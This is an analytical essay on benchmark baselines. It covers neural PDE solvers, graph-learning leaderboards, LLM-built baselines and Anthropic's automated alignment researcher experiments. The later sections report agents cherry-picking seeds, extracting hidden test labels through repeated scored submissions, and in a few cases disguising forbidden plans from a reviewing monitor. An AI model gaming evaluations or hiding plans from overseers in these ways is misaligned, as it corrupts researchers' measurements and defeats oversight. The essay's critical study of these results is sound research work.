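In *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, Huang and Stuart (2026) followed both rules on three problems: flow through porous ground, fluid flow over time, and air pressure on the surface of a vehicle. They chose a suitable standard solver for each and plotted the computation each method needed against its error. On all three problems, the neural networks were substantially faster at low to moderate accuracy, but the standard solvers did better at high accuracy. Machine learning does have an advantage here, but over a narrower range than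 the early papers claimed.

Huang and Stuart deliberately left out the cost of training, which favors the networks. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, put it back in. Let C be the cost of one standard solution, c the cost of one answer from the network, N the number of training solutions and T the cost of training. The network saves money only if the number of queries Q satisfies

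Q > (N · C + T) / (C − c).

The right-hand side is always larger than N. A network trained on 1,000 standard solutions would have to answer more than 1,000 queries before it saved any time overall, even if training and answering were instant. In an experiment on flow through porous ground, with 1,000 training solutions, Huang and colleagues put the break-even point at about 30,000 queries on a 64-by-64 grid and 900,000 on a 512-by-512 grid. They also recalculated the speed-up for a well-known application in which the network was 440 times faster per query, and got about 1.5 times when they included data and training.

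### A count by language model: graph learning

McGreivy and Hakim stopped searching in April 2023, and extending their count would require more expert reading. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) automated much of this work for graph learning. Graph learning trains models on data made of nodes and links, such as molecules or networks of papers that cite each other. Ritzert used language models to select relevant papers, find their results tables, and copy each method, dataset and score. By mid-October 2026 the collection held 27,723 results on 111 datasets from 885 peer-reviewed papers.

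Ritzert then checked whether another paper had already reported a significantly better score for the same method on the same dataset, and found that this was true of at least one result in 67.1% of papers. He calls these stale baselines, but the count also includes mistuned ones, because it combines copied scores with scores researchers got by running the method themselves.

A paper counts towards the 67.1% even if only one result in its tables falls short, and that result may have no bearing on its main claim. The papers average 31 extracted results each. If every result had an independent 3.5% chance of falling short, about 67% of papers with 31 results would have at least one that did. The share of individual results is therefore more informative. Among all results that Ritzert could compare, 16.8% were significantly below an earlier published value, and 24.8% were below an earlier or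 later one.

Several features of the method push these figures up:

- Ritzert did not correct for multiple comparisons. Suppose 20 earlier papers ran a method equally well, and each has a 2.5% chance of scoring significantly higher by luck. The chance that at least one does so could then be as high as 40%. This is another form of best-of-N inflation.
- If neither paper gives a standard deviation, any difference counts as significant.
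- The collection may merge results from different test protocols despite checks meant to prevent this. A higher score may come from an easier protocol.
- Methods with the same name may differ. One team's "GCN", a standard network that combines information from neighbouring nodes, may include extra connections that another team's does not.

Missing data has the opposite effect. In a check of ten papers, 99.2% of the extracted results were correct, but the program had found only 63.9% of the results it should have. The collection therefore probably lacks some better published scores. The size of the net error is unknown, so the 16.8% is better read as a sign that the problem is common than as a precise rate.

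### How far below the known value?

A baseline that is significantly too low may still be only slightly too low. To measure severity, Ritzert calculates how much of the distance to the best known score disappears when the better published value replaces the one in the table:

severity = |table value − best published value for the method| / |table value − best known score by any method|.

Suppose the best known accuracy on a dataset is 90%. One paper reports 80% for a baseline, but another paper reported 85% for the same method. Replacing 80% with 85% closes 5 points of the 10-point gap to the best accuracy, so the severity is 0.5.

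The severity was at least 0.5 in 38.5% of the cases in which a better value existed. Results with a severity that high make up a much smaller share of all comparable results, perhaps 6% to 10%. Among cases with a better value, the share ranged from 26.2% on citation networks to 75.0% on the Long Range Graph Benchmark, a set of tasks meant to test whether a model can connect distant parts of a graph. A GCN holds the best known score on one of the benchmark's datasets, but the paper that introduced the benchmark reported a much lower score for it. Replacing the old score closes the whole gap to the best known score. The low original scores had made newer transformer models look more useful on this benchmark than they were.

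Ritzert also looked at a simpler baseline, a network that ignores the links and uses only each node's own information. In 57.3% of the papers that use Cornell, a small and popular dataset, the best published score for such a network beats every graph method's score in the paper. This comparison favors the simple network, because its score is the best from the whole literature while the graph methods' scores come from one paper at a time. But if researchers include and tune this baseline, readers can at least see whether the links matter on a given dataset.

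Stale baselines were less common on the Open Graph Benchmark, which has a public leaderboard. Ritzert thinks this is because researchers can easily look up the best known score there. His own website similarly shows each paper's results next to the leading scores for the dataset, and it adds the two standard baselines if the paper left them out.

### Baselines that a language model built

A leaderboard doesn't help if nobody has run a good baseline on the task. This is common in the natural sciences, where a paper often introduces a new dataset together with a new deep-learning method. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could supply the missing baseline.

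Ellington and colleagues took 36 prediction tasks from articles published between January 2024 and September 2026 in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. The tasks include predicting how well a substance dissolves and how strongly a drug binds to a protein. For each task, Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, received the training data and the test inputs without their answers. It wrote one program and ran it once, with 30 minutes of computing time on four processor cores and no graphics processor, internet access or pretrained models. A separate program then scored the predictions. The researchers ran five independent attempts at each task and used the median score.

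To compare tasks with different measures, they define simple baseline strength as the share of the published method's advantage over a trivial predictor that the new baseline recovers:

strength = (baseline score − trivial score) / (published score − trivial score).

The trivial predictor typically gives the same answer every time, such as the average of the training data. If it scores 0.50, the published method 0.90 and the new baseline 0.88, the strength is (0.88 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.95. A strength of 0 means the baseline is no better than the trivial predictor, and 1 means it matches the published method.

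The median strength over the 36 tasks was 95.5%, and the mean was 85.7%. On 12 tasks, the baseline matched or beat the published score. On six, including predicting where in the cell a protein is found and whether two strands of DNA bind, it recovered less than half of the advantage. All six supplied raw sequences, text descriptions of structures or atomic coordinates, from which a program has to extract useful features. The type of input can't fully explain the low strengths, because several other tasks with such inputs had strengths close to 100%.

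### How much the 95.5% can support

A high strength can hide a large difference in error. In the task of predicting the energies of carbon chains, the trivial predictor's error is 11.2 and the published method's is 0.254. A baseline with a strength of 0.95 would have an error of about 0.80, more than three times the published one. Chemists who need accurate energies would not consider the two nearly equal. The count of 12 tasks matched or beaten avoids this problem, because a strength of 1 means the baseline's score equals the published one, whatever the trivial predictor is.

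The agent also knew what score to aim for on most tasks, because it read documentation that stated the published result for at least 23 of the 36. This didn't reveal the test answers, and with only one run the agent could not keep adjusting its program until it reached the target. Some reassurance comes from a second experiment on nine tasks, in which the agent did not read this documentation and Ellington and colleagues masked published scores in any text they supplied. Four of the nine tasks also belong to the main set, and on three of them the result was about the same. On the fourth, predicting finger forces from nerve signals, the strength fell from 1.01 to 0.15. The missing documentation also included an instruction to fit a separate model for each person and direction of movement, and the lack of that instruction may explain the drop better than the lack of a target score.

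The same experiment tested whether Claude remembered these datasets from its training. The median strength was 0.88 with the full paper and all the data, and 0.82 with the data but no text from the paper. It fell to 0.17 with the test inputs and the paper's abstract but no training data. Most of the performance therefore came from the data the agent received. Claude may still have known from its general training which methods tend to work on such problems, but a human expert would use that knowledge too.

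Of the 180 attempts, 23 produced no score, and Ellington and colleagues left these out of the medians. Counting them as zero lowers the mean from 85.7% to 79.6% but leaves the median at 95.5%. Nearly all the failures were ordinary programming errors, which a user could have fixed by rerunning the tool. But all six low-scoring tasks had at least one failed attempt, and two had only two scores each, so the results for the hardest tasks are the least certain.

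Many of the baselines were not simple in the usual sense. Of the 157 programs that produced a score, 85 used gradient-boosted trees, a standard method that combines many small decision trees, and 47 used PyTorch, a library for neural networks. The instructions asked for a "reasonable" baseline, not necessarily a simple one. If a small neural network matches the published method, that suggests the method's added complexity is unnecessary, but it doesn't show that the task can be done without deep learning.

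The result is also limited to studies that released their data, as all 36 did. Baselines in other papers may be better or worse. Ellington and colleagues also did not rerun the published methods. For 13 tasks, the published score came from a study that had used several splits of the data, while the new baseline used only one, so a narrow win could be due to an easier split. Some of the published methods might also improve with more tuning.

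### What an automatic baseline is good for

An automatic baseline gets one run and 30 minutes, probably far less effort than the inventors spent on their own method. A win is therefore more informative than a loss, which may only mean that the agent wrote a poor program. More effort can reduce this doubt. On the nine tasks, letting the agent revise its program for up to five hours raised the mean strength from 0.88 to 0.96, but the gain was not statistically significant, and the longer runs also had access to the published scores.

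Automation also makes it easier to build baselines independently of the new method's inventor. Reiter advised having someone else implement and tune them, but few colleagues have time to do this, and reviewers rarely do. A program that needs half an hour on an ordinary processor makes the advice practical, and the agent that writes it doesn't benefit if the new method wins. Ellington and colleagues did have a stake in high baseline scores, which make their tool look useful, whereas the inventor of a new method usually benefits from low ones.

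The baseline's independence depends on who runs the agent. An inventor who writes the task description, runs the agent five times and reports the weakest result controls the baseline as much as if she had programmed it herself. A reviewer or journal could instead run the agent, fix the number of attempts in advance and publish every score, including the failures.

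## Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment: seven human days against 800 agent hours

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which two researchers tuned the baselines and nine AI agents searched for methods to beat them. This reversed the roles in Ellington and colleagues' study, where an AI agent built the baselines. Anthropic calls its agents automated alignment researchers (AARs). They propose ideas, run experiments and analyze the results for problems in alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. On a scale where 1 is the ideal outcome, the best human-tuned baseline scored 0.23 and the agents reached 0.97.

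### A weak teacher and a strong student

The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which OpenAI researchers had studied in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). Future AI systems may do work that people can't reliably check, such as writing a million lines of code, so people would have to train them with feedback that is often wrong. Researchers can't yet experiment on such systems, so Burns and colleagues used a small language model in place of the human and a larger one in place of the superhuman system.

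They first train the small model on correct labels and have it label new examples, which it does with some mistakes. They then train the larger model, the student, on these weak labels. Finally, they train another copy of the larger model on correct labels to see how well the student could have done with a perfect teacher. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

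where each term is a score on test data and the ceiling is the score of the copy that had correct labels.

Suppose the task is to pick the better of two chat answers. The teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that is right 65% of the time has a PGR of 0.25, and one that is right 79% of the time has a PGR of 0.95. A student that copies the teacher, mistakes included, gets 0. Because the gap is 20 points, each point of accuracy changes the PGR by 0.05.

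A student can beat its teacher because it learned a great deal in its original training, and weak labels may be enough to bring that knowledge out. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 labelled the data. On predicting which chat answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. Burns and colleagues tried adding a confidence loss, which encourages the student to keep its own confident predictions even if the teacher disagrees. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, but it made smaller students slightly worse. While developing their methods, they used the correct labels to compare them, but they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks throughout the project.

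EleutherAI, an open-model research group, found it hard to improve on plain training with weak labels. Its teacher was Qwen1.5 0.5B and its student was Llama 3 8B. The student beat the teacher on all 21 datasets where there was room to improve. The group then tried relabelling the data with the trained student, three changes to the loss, and several ways of correcting or filtering the labels with simple classifiers on the student's activations. None helped consistently. One of the loss changes, the confidence loss, came closest. It beat the ordinary loss on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks, but cautions that larger models may behave differently.

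### Four tuned methods and nine agents

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical report on Anthropic's experiment, used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. There were three tasks, each with two possible answers: choosing the better of two chat responses, judging whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct, and judging whether a program is correct. Each task had one test set similar to the training data and another that was harder or came from a different source. The main experiment used the chat task because the agents found ways to solve the other two without using the teacher.

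Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods:

- training on all the weak labels
- training only on the labels the teacher was confident about
- unsupervised elicitation, which starts from the student's own answers before any training
- critic training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach the student to write critiques that help the teacher

They also gave the untrained student a prompt that Anthropic had optimized heavily for its own base models. The best PGR on the chat task was 0.23.

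Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each had an isolated workspace, the code for the baselines, a forum for sharing results with the others, and a server that returned a PGR for any set of predictions. Each was given a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 within five days. The work took 800 cumulative hours, or about 89 per agent, and cost roughly $18,000.

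The technical report describes five of the agents' methods.

| Method | What it does | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| CCS with evolution strategy | Weights the weak labels by a signal found in the student's activations, trains the student to give the same choice when the two answers swap places, and combines 16 students | 0.93 |
| EM posterior | Estimates where the teacher tends to be wrong and corrects its labels | 0.78 |
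| Overlap density | Trains on the half of the examples whose labels best fit patterns in the student's activations | 0.75 |
| MDL curriculum | Trains on the half of the labels the teacher is most confident about, then on all of them at half the learning rate | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | Softens the labels of the examples from which the student learns least | 0.62 |
| Best human-tuned baseline | | 0.23 |

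The MDL curriculum is the most informative for judging the baselines. It closely resembles one of them, training on confident labels, but adds a second round of training on all the data. It scored about three times as high as the best baseline. The second round may be very valuable, or the agents may have found much better settings for the first round than the humans did. The score after the first round alone would help distinguish these explanations, but Wen and colleagues do not report it. It may be in the agents' logs, since the agents usually ran extensive ablations.

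The highest-scoring of these methods uses 16 students, which raises a similar question. Combining several models often improves accuracy whatever the training method, and Wen and colleagues do not report whether any baseline also combined several models.

### How many tries each side had

The experiment shows how far agents could improve on a week of human tuning. The humans tuned existing methods, while the agents started with the humans' code and could invent new methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's summary for general readers, describes the agents' work as "five further days". The experiment was not a race between agents and humans, although Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, summarizes the result as "automated research beats humans".

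The agents also had much more time. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in 112 hours, or 336 if they work around the clock. Hours are a poor measure of tuning budget, though, because an agent may spend much of its time waiting for a model to train. A training run took less than two hours, so the agents could have done at least 400 runs in sequence in 800 hours if they did nothing but train.

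Wen and colleagues do not give the number of scored trials for the humans or the agents. According to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization and PGR Metric*, an online summary of the released code's documentation, the code includes stored baseline results, but the summary does not give trial counts either. The agents could submit as many predictions for scoring as they liked. It is also unclear whether the humans, like the agents, chose their settings by test score.

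The designer's curse applies here too, because the 800 hours cover only the team that reached 0.97, not the many development runs in which Wen and colleagues learned how to set up the agents. They found, for example, that a fixed workflow made the agents do worse, and that the agents did best when they could search copies of one another's findings directly.

The choice of baselines is also open to question. The four tuned methods do not include the confidence loss, although EleutherAI's experiments suggest that it would have helped little with models of this size. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) had reported a PGR of up to 100% on some models with a human-designed method. That score may not be comparable, because PGR depends heavily on the models and the task, but it means that 0.23 can't be taken as the best that human researchers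 have achieved on weak-to-strong supervision in general.

### A test set that guided the search

Anthropic's researchers kept the correct labels out of the agents' workspaces, but each submission to the server returned a PGR calculated from those labels. The agents used these scores to decide what to try next. The test set was therefore "essentially" a validation set, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge, and the 0.97 is not a held-out test score.

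Some agents exploited this with random seeds. In an extreme case, an agent trained a model with many seeds, used the best-scoring one to train the next generation of models, and repeated the process. This is best-of-N inflation, with the added problem that each generation starts from a model chosen for its lucky score.

Selecting the best of many runs could account for part of the gain. As a rough estimate, if repeated runs of one method varied with a standard deviation of 0.05 in PGR, the best of 1,000 runs would average about 0.16 above the method's true level, which would raise 0.23 to 0.39. The real standard deviation may be different, and selection over several generations could add more, but luck alone is unlikely to explain a rise to 0.97.

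Agents also used the server to extract correct labels. With a test set of 1,000 examples and a gap of 20 points between teacher and ceiling, if an agent resubmits its predictions with one answer changed, the PGR rises or falls by 0.005, which reveals the right answer. The agents did this for the five examples they were least sure about. On the coding task, they wrote and ran tests to find out which programs worked. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks.

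Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified entries that used hacks like these, but its examples are shortcuts on the mathematics and coding tasks. It does not make clear whether it also removed entries with cherry-picked seeds. A limit on submissions would have helped only if it were very strict, such as about ten over hundreds of hours. Wen and colleagues found that with looser limits, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and still used the same tricks.

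Other teams have also seen agents exploit noisy scores. In *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, researchers at Arcadia Impact describe an agent that concluded the score was mostly noise and made more than ten nearly identical submissions in a row to get a lucky score. A commenter on their post had told Claude that a hidden test set would decide its true score, but its last 13 submissions were still the same algorithm with different seeds.

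Researchers can withhold the test data until the end. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a study of agents working on scientific prediction tasks, instructs the agent to check its ideas on training or validation data. Only the operator runs the test, after the agent has finished. The agent therefore can't use the test score to guide its search, though this doesn't make the baseline any better tuned.

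### Moving the methods elsewhere

Wen and colleagues tested two of the agents' methods on the mathematics and coding tasks, which the agents had not used in their search for methods. They allowed retuning but no other changes. The method with the best chat score had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, where it was still double the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on coding. It relied on the student's answers before training, which were much weaker for code.

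This is better evidence than the score of 0.97, because neither lucky seeds nor labels extracted from the chat task would help on a mathematics test. The best method is therefore likely to be good. But if the retuning used PGR on the new tasks, the test still favors the agents' methods, and Wen and colleagues do not report how many settings they tried. Retuning by PGR would also require correct labels, which people supervising a superhuman system would not have. The score with settings carried over unchanged from the chat task would be more relevant to their situation.

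Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system and data about which chat answers people find more helpful. The evaluation score rose by 0.5 points (not a PGR of 0.5), which was within the noise. The method relies on the untrained model's preference between two answers, and on the production data these preferences were too weak to correct the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they elicited the preferences poorly, because they only asked the model to choose A or B in a single token, without letting it reason first.

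The headline of The Decoder's press report *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* adds that the results then "vanished in production", which goes a little too far. Anthropic calls the method it tried in production the agents' "most effective", but the technical report identifies it as the EM posterior method, which scored 0.78 on the chat task. The method that reached 0.97 apparently never had a production trial, and one failed trial of another method is weak evidence about whether it would have worked. Still, there is no evidence yet that any of the agents' methods improves a commercial model.

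### Better ideas or more search

The results support the claim that agents can search effectively for solutions to this problem. For about $18,000, they found at least one method that scored far above the baselines on the chat task and did well on two other tasks. Someone who only wants a better weak-to-strong method for these models doesn't need to know whether the method came from a clever idea or from hundreds of tries.

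The stronger claim, that the agents "outperform human researchers", depends on where the gain came from. Because the agents had the larger budget, the gap of 0.74 could be due to better ideas, more search or both. Several details of the experiment suggest that search and human guidance mattered:

- Without different starting directions from humans, a second team of nine agents soon converged on a few similar ideas. Its best PGR was almost three times the human baseline, so below 0.69. Wen and colleagues describe only one team for each arrangement, so some of the difference from 0.97 may be chance.
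- Early in the search, the agents' methods became more complex as their scores rose. Later the scores kept rising while complexity hardly changed. This could reflect better simple ideas, but it is also what tuning and seed selection would produce.
- Anthropic itself suggests that agents may make up for a lack of "research taste", a sense of which ideas will work, by running very many cheap experiments.

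The experiment lacks an arm in which nine agents, with the same 800 hours, server and forum, tune only the four existing methods and the prompt. The researchers would need to decide beforehand what counts as tuning. Changing the learning rate or the confidence cutoff clearly counts, and combining 16 students should be allowed if it is allowed for the new methods. The researchers would then test each side's final choice once, on new examples not used in the search.

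If the old methods reached 0.80 in this arm, the extra search would account for 0.57 of the 0.74, or 77%, and the new ideas for the rest. If they reached 0.30, search would account for 9%, and the case for the agents' ideas would be strong. The experiment would be affordable. At $22 an hour, a smaller version with 100 agent hours would cost about $2,200. Anthropic has released the code and data, but as of October 2026 nobody seems to have published this comparison or an independent replication.

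In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) cite the experiment as an example of agents optimizing a measure of alignment. They argue that even research tasks with apparently clear criteria contain many judgement calls. PGR is a clear criterion once someone has chosen the models and data, but deciding which four methods to tune and whether seven days of tuning was enough still required judgement.

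Wen and colleagues acknowledge many limits of their work. They warn that agents are particularly good at finding tricks specific to one dataset or model, and that ideas found on small models may fail on large ones. They recommend searching on several datasets at once and testing the results on entirely new ones. Anthropic adds that it deliberately chose a problem that is unusually well suited to automation because success is measured by a single number. These caveats concern how far the agents' methods will generalize, and none addresses the difference in tuning budgets.

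Tuning the old methods equally would still not show whether agents are better researchers than people. That would require comparing them with people who are also trying to invent new methods, with comparable time and computing power. Anthropic's later study of ten alignment failures, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), used 28 experienced safety researchers as its human baseline.

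## Anthropic's ten alignment failures: what the agents' methods were compared with

In the weak-to-strong experiment, people spent a week tuning the baselines. The human baseline in Anthropic's next study was a set of written proposals that their writers had no chance to test.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AARs, here running on Claude Opus 4.8, that devise training methods against ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models. These include deception, in which a model under pressure states something it knows to be false; sycophancy, in which it goes along with a user's mistaken belief; and prompt injection, in which it follows instructions hidden in a document it is processing.

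Each failure had its own target model, with 2 to 7 billion weights, and its own team of five agents. Other agents first surveyed the literature for the team. An agent then proposed a method, described it in writing before seeing any result, and trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agents shared their code and scores. The team continued until the scores stopped rising, for up to 48 hours. A monitoring model rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a larger model.

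### The untrained model as zero

Each failure has three to five benchmarks for the agents to optimize. On each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that training achieves:

closed fraction = (trained score − untrained score) / (1 − untrained score).

On each benchmark, the untrained model scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. The overall score is the geometric mean of the benchmark scores, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. Scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0 have a geometric mean of 0, although their arithmetic mean is 0.37. Raising the last score to 0.01 lifts the geometric mean to 0.14, and raising it to 0.1 lifts it to 0.31. The rule keeps agents from neglecting a hard benchmark, but a method that works well on two benchmarks and does nothing on the third scores 0 overall.

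The agents' best scores ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants. For each failure, Chen and colleagues chose the target model with the most room to improve. This is sensible for testing repairs, but an untrained model is an easy baseline to beat. The paper does not report how much a simple instruction in the prompt would have helped. One of the human proposals cites an experiment in which honesty instructions raised honesty under pressure by 9 to 12 points, so a prompted model would have been a useful second baseline.

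A method also had to pass a capability check on general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. It failed only if the 95% confidence interval for the trained model lay entirely below the interval for the untrained one. This test is lenient because, with 200 questions and an accuracy of 75%, a method fails only if accuracy drops by about 13 points or more, whereas an ordinary significance test would detect a drop of about 9. The winning methods lowered the instruction-following score on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that capability is unchanged.

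### No tuned published method

Neither the main text nor the appendices report the best score of a published mitigation tuned with the agents' budget. The agents relied heavily on published work. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which builds on a technique from 2023. Much of the winning method's score may therefore come from that technique, but readers can't tell how much the agents added without a score for a tuned version of the original.

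The closest substitute is a set of searches on sycophancy, in which Chen and colleagues ran the agents again but limited the kinds of training the agents could use. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers. Self-distillation trains it to match the output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself.

| What the agents could use | Best of the first 150 methods | Best of the whole run |
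|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, any permitted data | 2.9% | 4.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, unchanged public data | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning and self-distillation, any permitted data | 16.5% | 18.7% |
| Any method | 23.3% | 26.4% |

The weak-to-strong experiment had no arm of this kind. The results suggest that 150 attempts at plain fine-tuning are not enough and that the choice of training objective matters. But each search ran only once, and Chen and colleagues did not test the winning methods from the restricted searches on held-out data.

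The scoring rule also magnifies the unrestricted winner's lead over plain fine-tuning. On one of the three sycophancy benchmarks, the best plain fine-tuning method with any permitted data closed 37.0% of the gap, and the unrestricted winner closed 67.7%. On another, they closed 1.1% and 33.3%. The overall scores imply about 2% and 8% on the third. By the arithmetic mean, the two methods would score about 13% and 36%, so the winner's score would be less than three times as high instead of nearly six.

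### Thirty ideas that nobody tuned

For the human baseline, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each researcher had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea to specify a training objective and data, with the same rules and list of benchmarks as the agents. Chen and colleagues then implemented each idea and trained the target model with three random seeds. The researchers could not revise an idea after seeing its score.

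The human ideas covered seven of the ten failures. A score of 0 in the table means no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

| Failure | Human ideas | Best human score | Best agent score | Hours until the agents led |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 6 | 51% | 82% | 9.7 |
| Jailbreaks | 7 | 10% | 67% | 14.5 |
| Sycophancy | 4 | 12% | 26% | 7.4 |
| Prompt injection | 3 | 2% | 79% | 2.8 |
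| Power seeking | 1 | 0 | 41% | 3.5 |
| Social bias | 4 | 0 | 60% | 6.7 |
| Reward hacking | 5 | 0 | 96% | 0.0 |

On three of the seven failures, the agents only had to beat zero. For power seeking, Chen and colleagues timed the agents against the 23% safety score of the only human idea, which had failed the capability check. Two other ideas, one on deception (68%) and one on prompt injection (15%), also seem to have failed the check despite scoring higher on safety than the best human idea in the table.

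The scoring rules made the lack of revision a particular disadvantage for the human ideas. A method scored zero if it left even one benchmark unimproved or failed the capability check. An agent could see its score on each benchmark and work on the one that hadn't improved, or try a lower learning rate if its method failed the capability check. A human idea kept its zero even if a small change would have fixed it. The zeros therefore show that the first versions of these ideas failed, but provide little evidence of how good the ideas could have become.

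The deception methods can be compared more closely because the paper prints both the best human idea and the best agent method. Chen and colleagues note that the two share a core mechanism, which is to train the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure, using its own honest answers as examples. The human proposal suggested a learning rate of about 0.0001 and roughly 1,000 examples as "starting values to tune", but nobody tuned them against the benchmarks. The agents' method, which came out of a search through more than 150 methods, used a learning rate of 0.00005 and 2,000 to 2,600 examples. It also added pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a planted statement is true. That addition may be valuable, but the comparison can't separate its effect from the effect of better settings.

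A second experiment put more effort into developing human ideas. In thirty new runs, the agents were each time given one human idea and told to implement it faithfully, then improve it. In thirty others, the agents chose their own direction. Both groups reached similar scores. Chen and colleagues conclude that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. The result also suggests that human ideas were no worse as starting points, and that much of the gap in the table came from the search that followed. But the agents were free to abandon the human ideas, so this was not a clean test of them. In a related test on jailbreaks, teams that started from five different human ideas lost their extra variety within about 20 methods.

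Chen and colleagues decline to treat the human arm as a direct comparison because its participants could not revise their ideas. They present it as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine them. They also acknowledge that the 28 participants may not represent the strongest alignment researchers.

The evidence does support the claim that the agents cost less than the researchers. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, excluding the graphics processor, while the researchers received $150 an hour. A team of five agents took the lead after 6.4 hours on average, or 32 agent hours, at a cost of about $130. A single human idea could cost $1,200. A laboratory that wants a usable method cheaply has good reason to run the agents, regardless of which group would do better with equal effort.

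Anthropic's public summary makes a less careful comparison. For deception, it compares 85% for the agents with 20% for the humans. The 85% is the average for the winning methods from several runs, and the 20% is the average for all six human proposals, so the summary compares the best of many attempts with a typical single attempt. It also reports that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal. This is consistent with comparing Claude's 82% with the 68% for the idea that apparently failed the capability check. Compared with the 51% in the table, the lead would be about 60%.

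### The best of 150 methods

Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the agents' score is biased upwards, because it is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. If all 150 methods were equally good and the noise were independent and normal, the highest score would be too high by about 2.6 standard deviations on average. If the standard deviation were 3 points, which is plausible for three benchmarks with about 200 examples each, that would be about 8 points.

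The real inflation is probably smaller, since the methods differ in quality and this partly explains why the winner ranked first. Eight points would be a substantial part of the 14-point lead over the 68% idea on deception, but a minor part of the 57-point lead on jailbreaks.

The held-out results limit this worry further. For each failure, Chen and colleagues kept back one benchmark that the agents never saw, usually from a different dataset. For all ten failures, the method with the highest score on the optimized benchmarks beat the untrained model on the held-out one. A lucky score on the optimized benchmarks would not produce a gain on the held-out one, so the winning methods do change the models' behaviour. The researchers chose among the leading methods by held-out score for further tests, and the chosen methods also improved models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

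But these tests compare the agents' methods only with untrained models. The paper reports no held-out scores for the human ideas, so it shows the agents' lead over people only on the benchmarks the agents had optimized for.

A gain on a held-out benchmark can also be narrower than it looks. In one experiment, a team optimized a single prompt-injection benchmark and closed 70.9% of the gap on it. The team's winning method closed 69.4% of the gap on the benchmark held out for this failure, but it closed only 2.0% on another benchmark and widened the gap by 11.9% on a third. If Chen and colleagues had checked only the held-out benchmark, they would have concluded that the method generalized well. In the main experiment, the agents had to improve all three of the other benchmarks, which makes such a narrow success less likely.

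The behavioural audits are a more varied test. They use Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model invents a scenario and talks with the target model, and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The winning methods beat the untrained models on almost every failure. For two failures, Chen and colleagues also audited lower-ranked methods.

| Rank on the optimized benchmarks | Deception | Prompt injection |
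|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

On the audit, the winners did about as well as methods from the middle of the ranking. Chen and colleagues call this an open question because they audited only four methods per failure. If the pattern holds, the methods that lead on the optimized benchmarks may not lead on the audit, and a human idea with a middling benchmark score might do nearly as well there as the agents' best.

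Some agents deliberately tried to profit from noise. A monitor read the records of all 1,601 methods, and a second review confirmed cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4%. In 26 of the 39, the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some methods fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39, a lucky re-run of a method that already worked well, reached the top three methods for its alignment failure, and none became a reported winner.

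Removing these re-runs does not remove best-of-N inflation, because an agent that submits a trivial change also gets a new draw from the noise, and no rule forbids that. Running each winner on three fresh seeds, the same number the human ideas had, would deal with both cases.

### The released Claude Opus 4.8

The last comparison uses a much stronger target. Claude Sonnet 5 received an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 is slightly weaker than Opus 4.8 on a general capability index, so the experiment resembles a future in which a model helps align its successor. Sonnet 5 could only create training data, not change the training method. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

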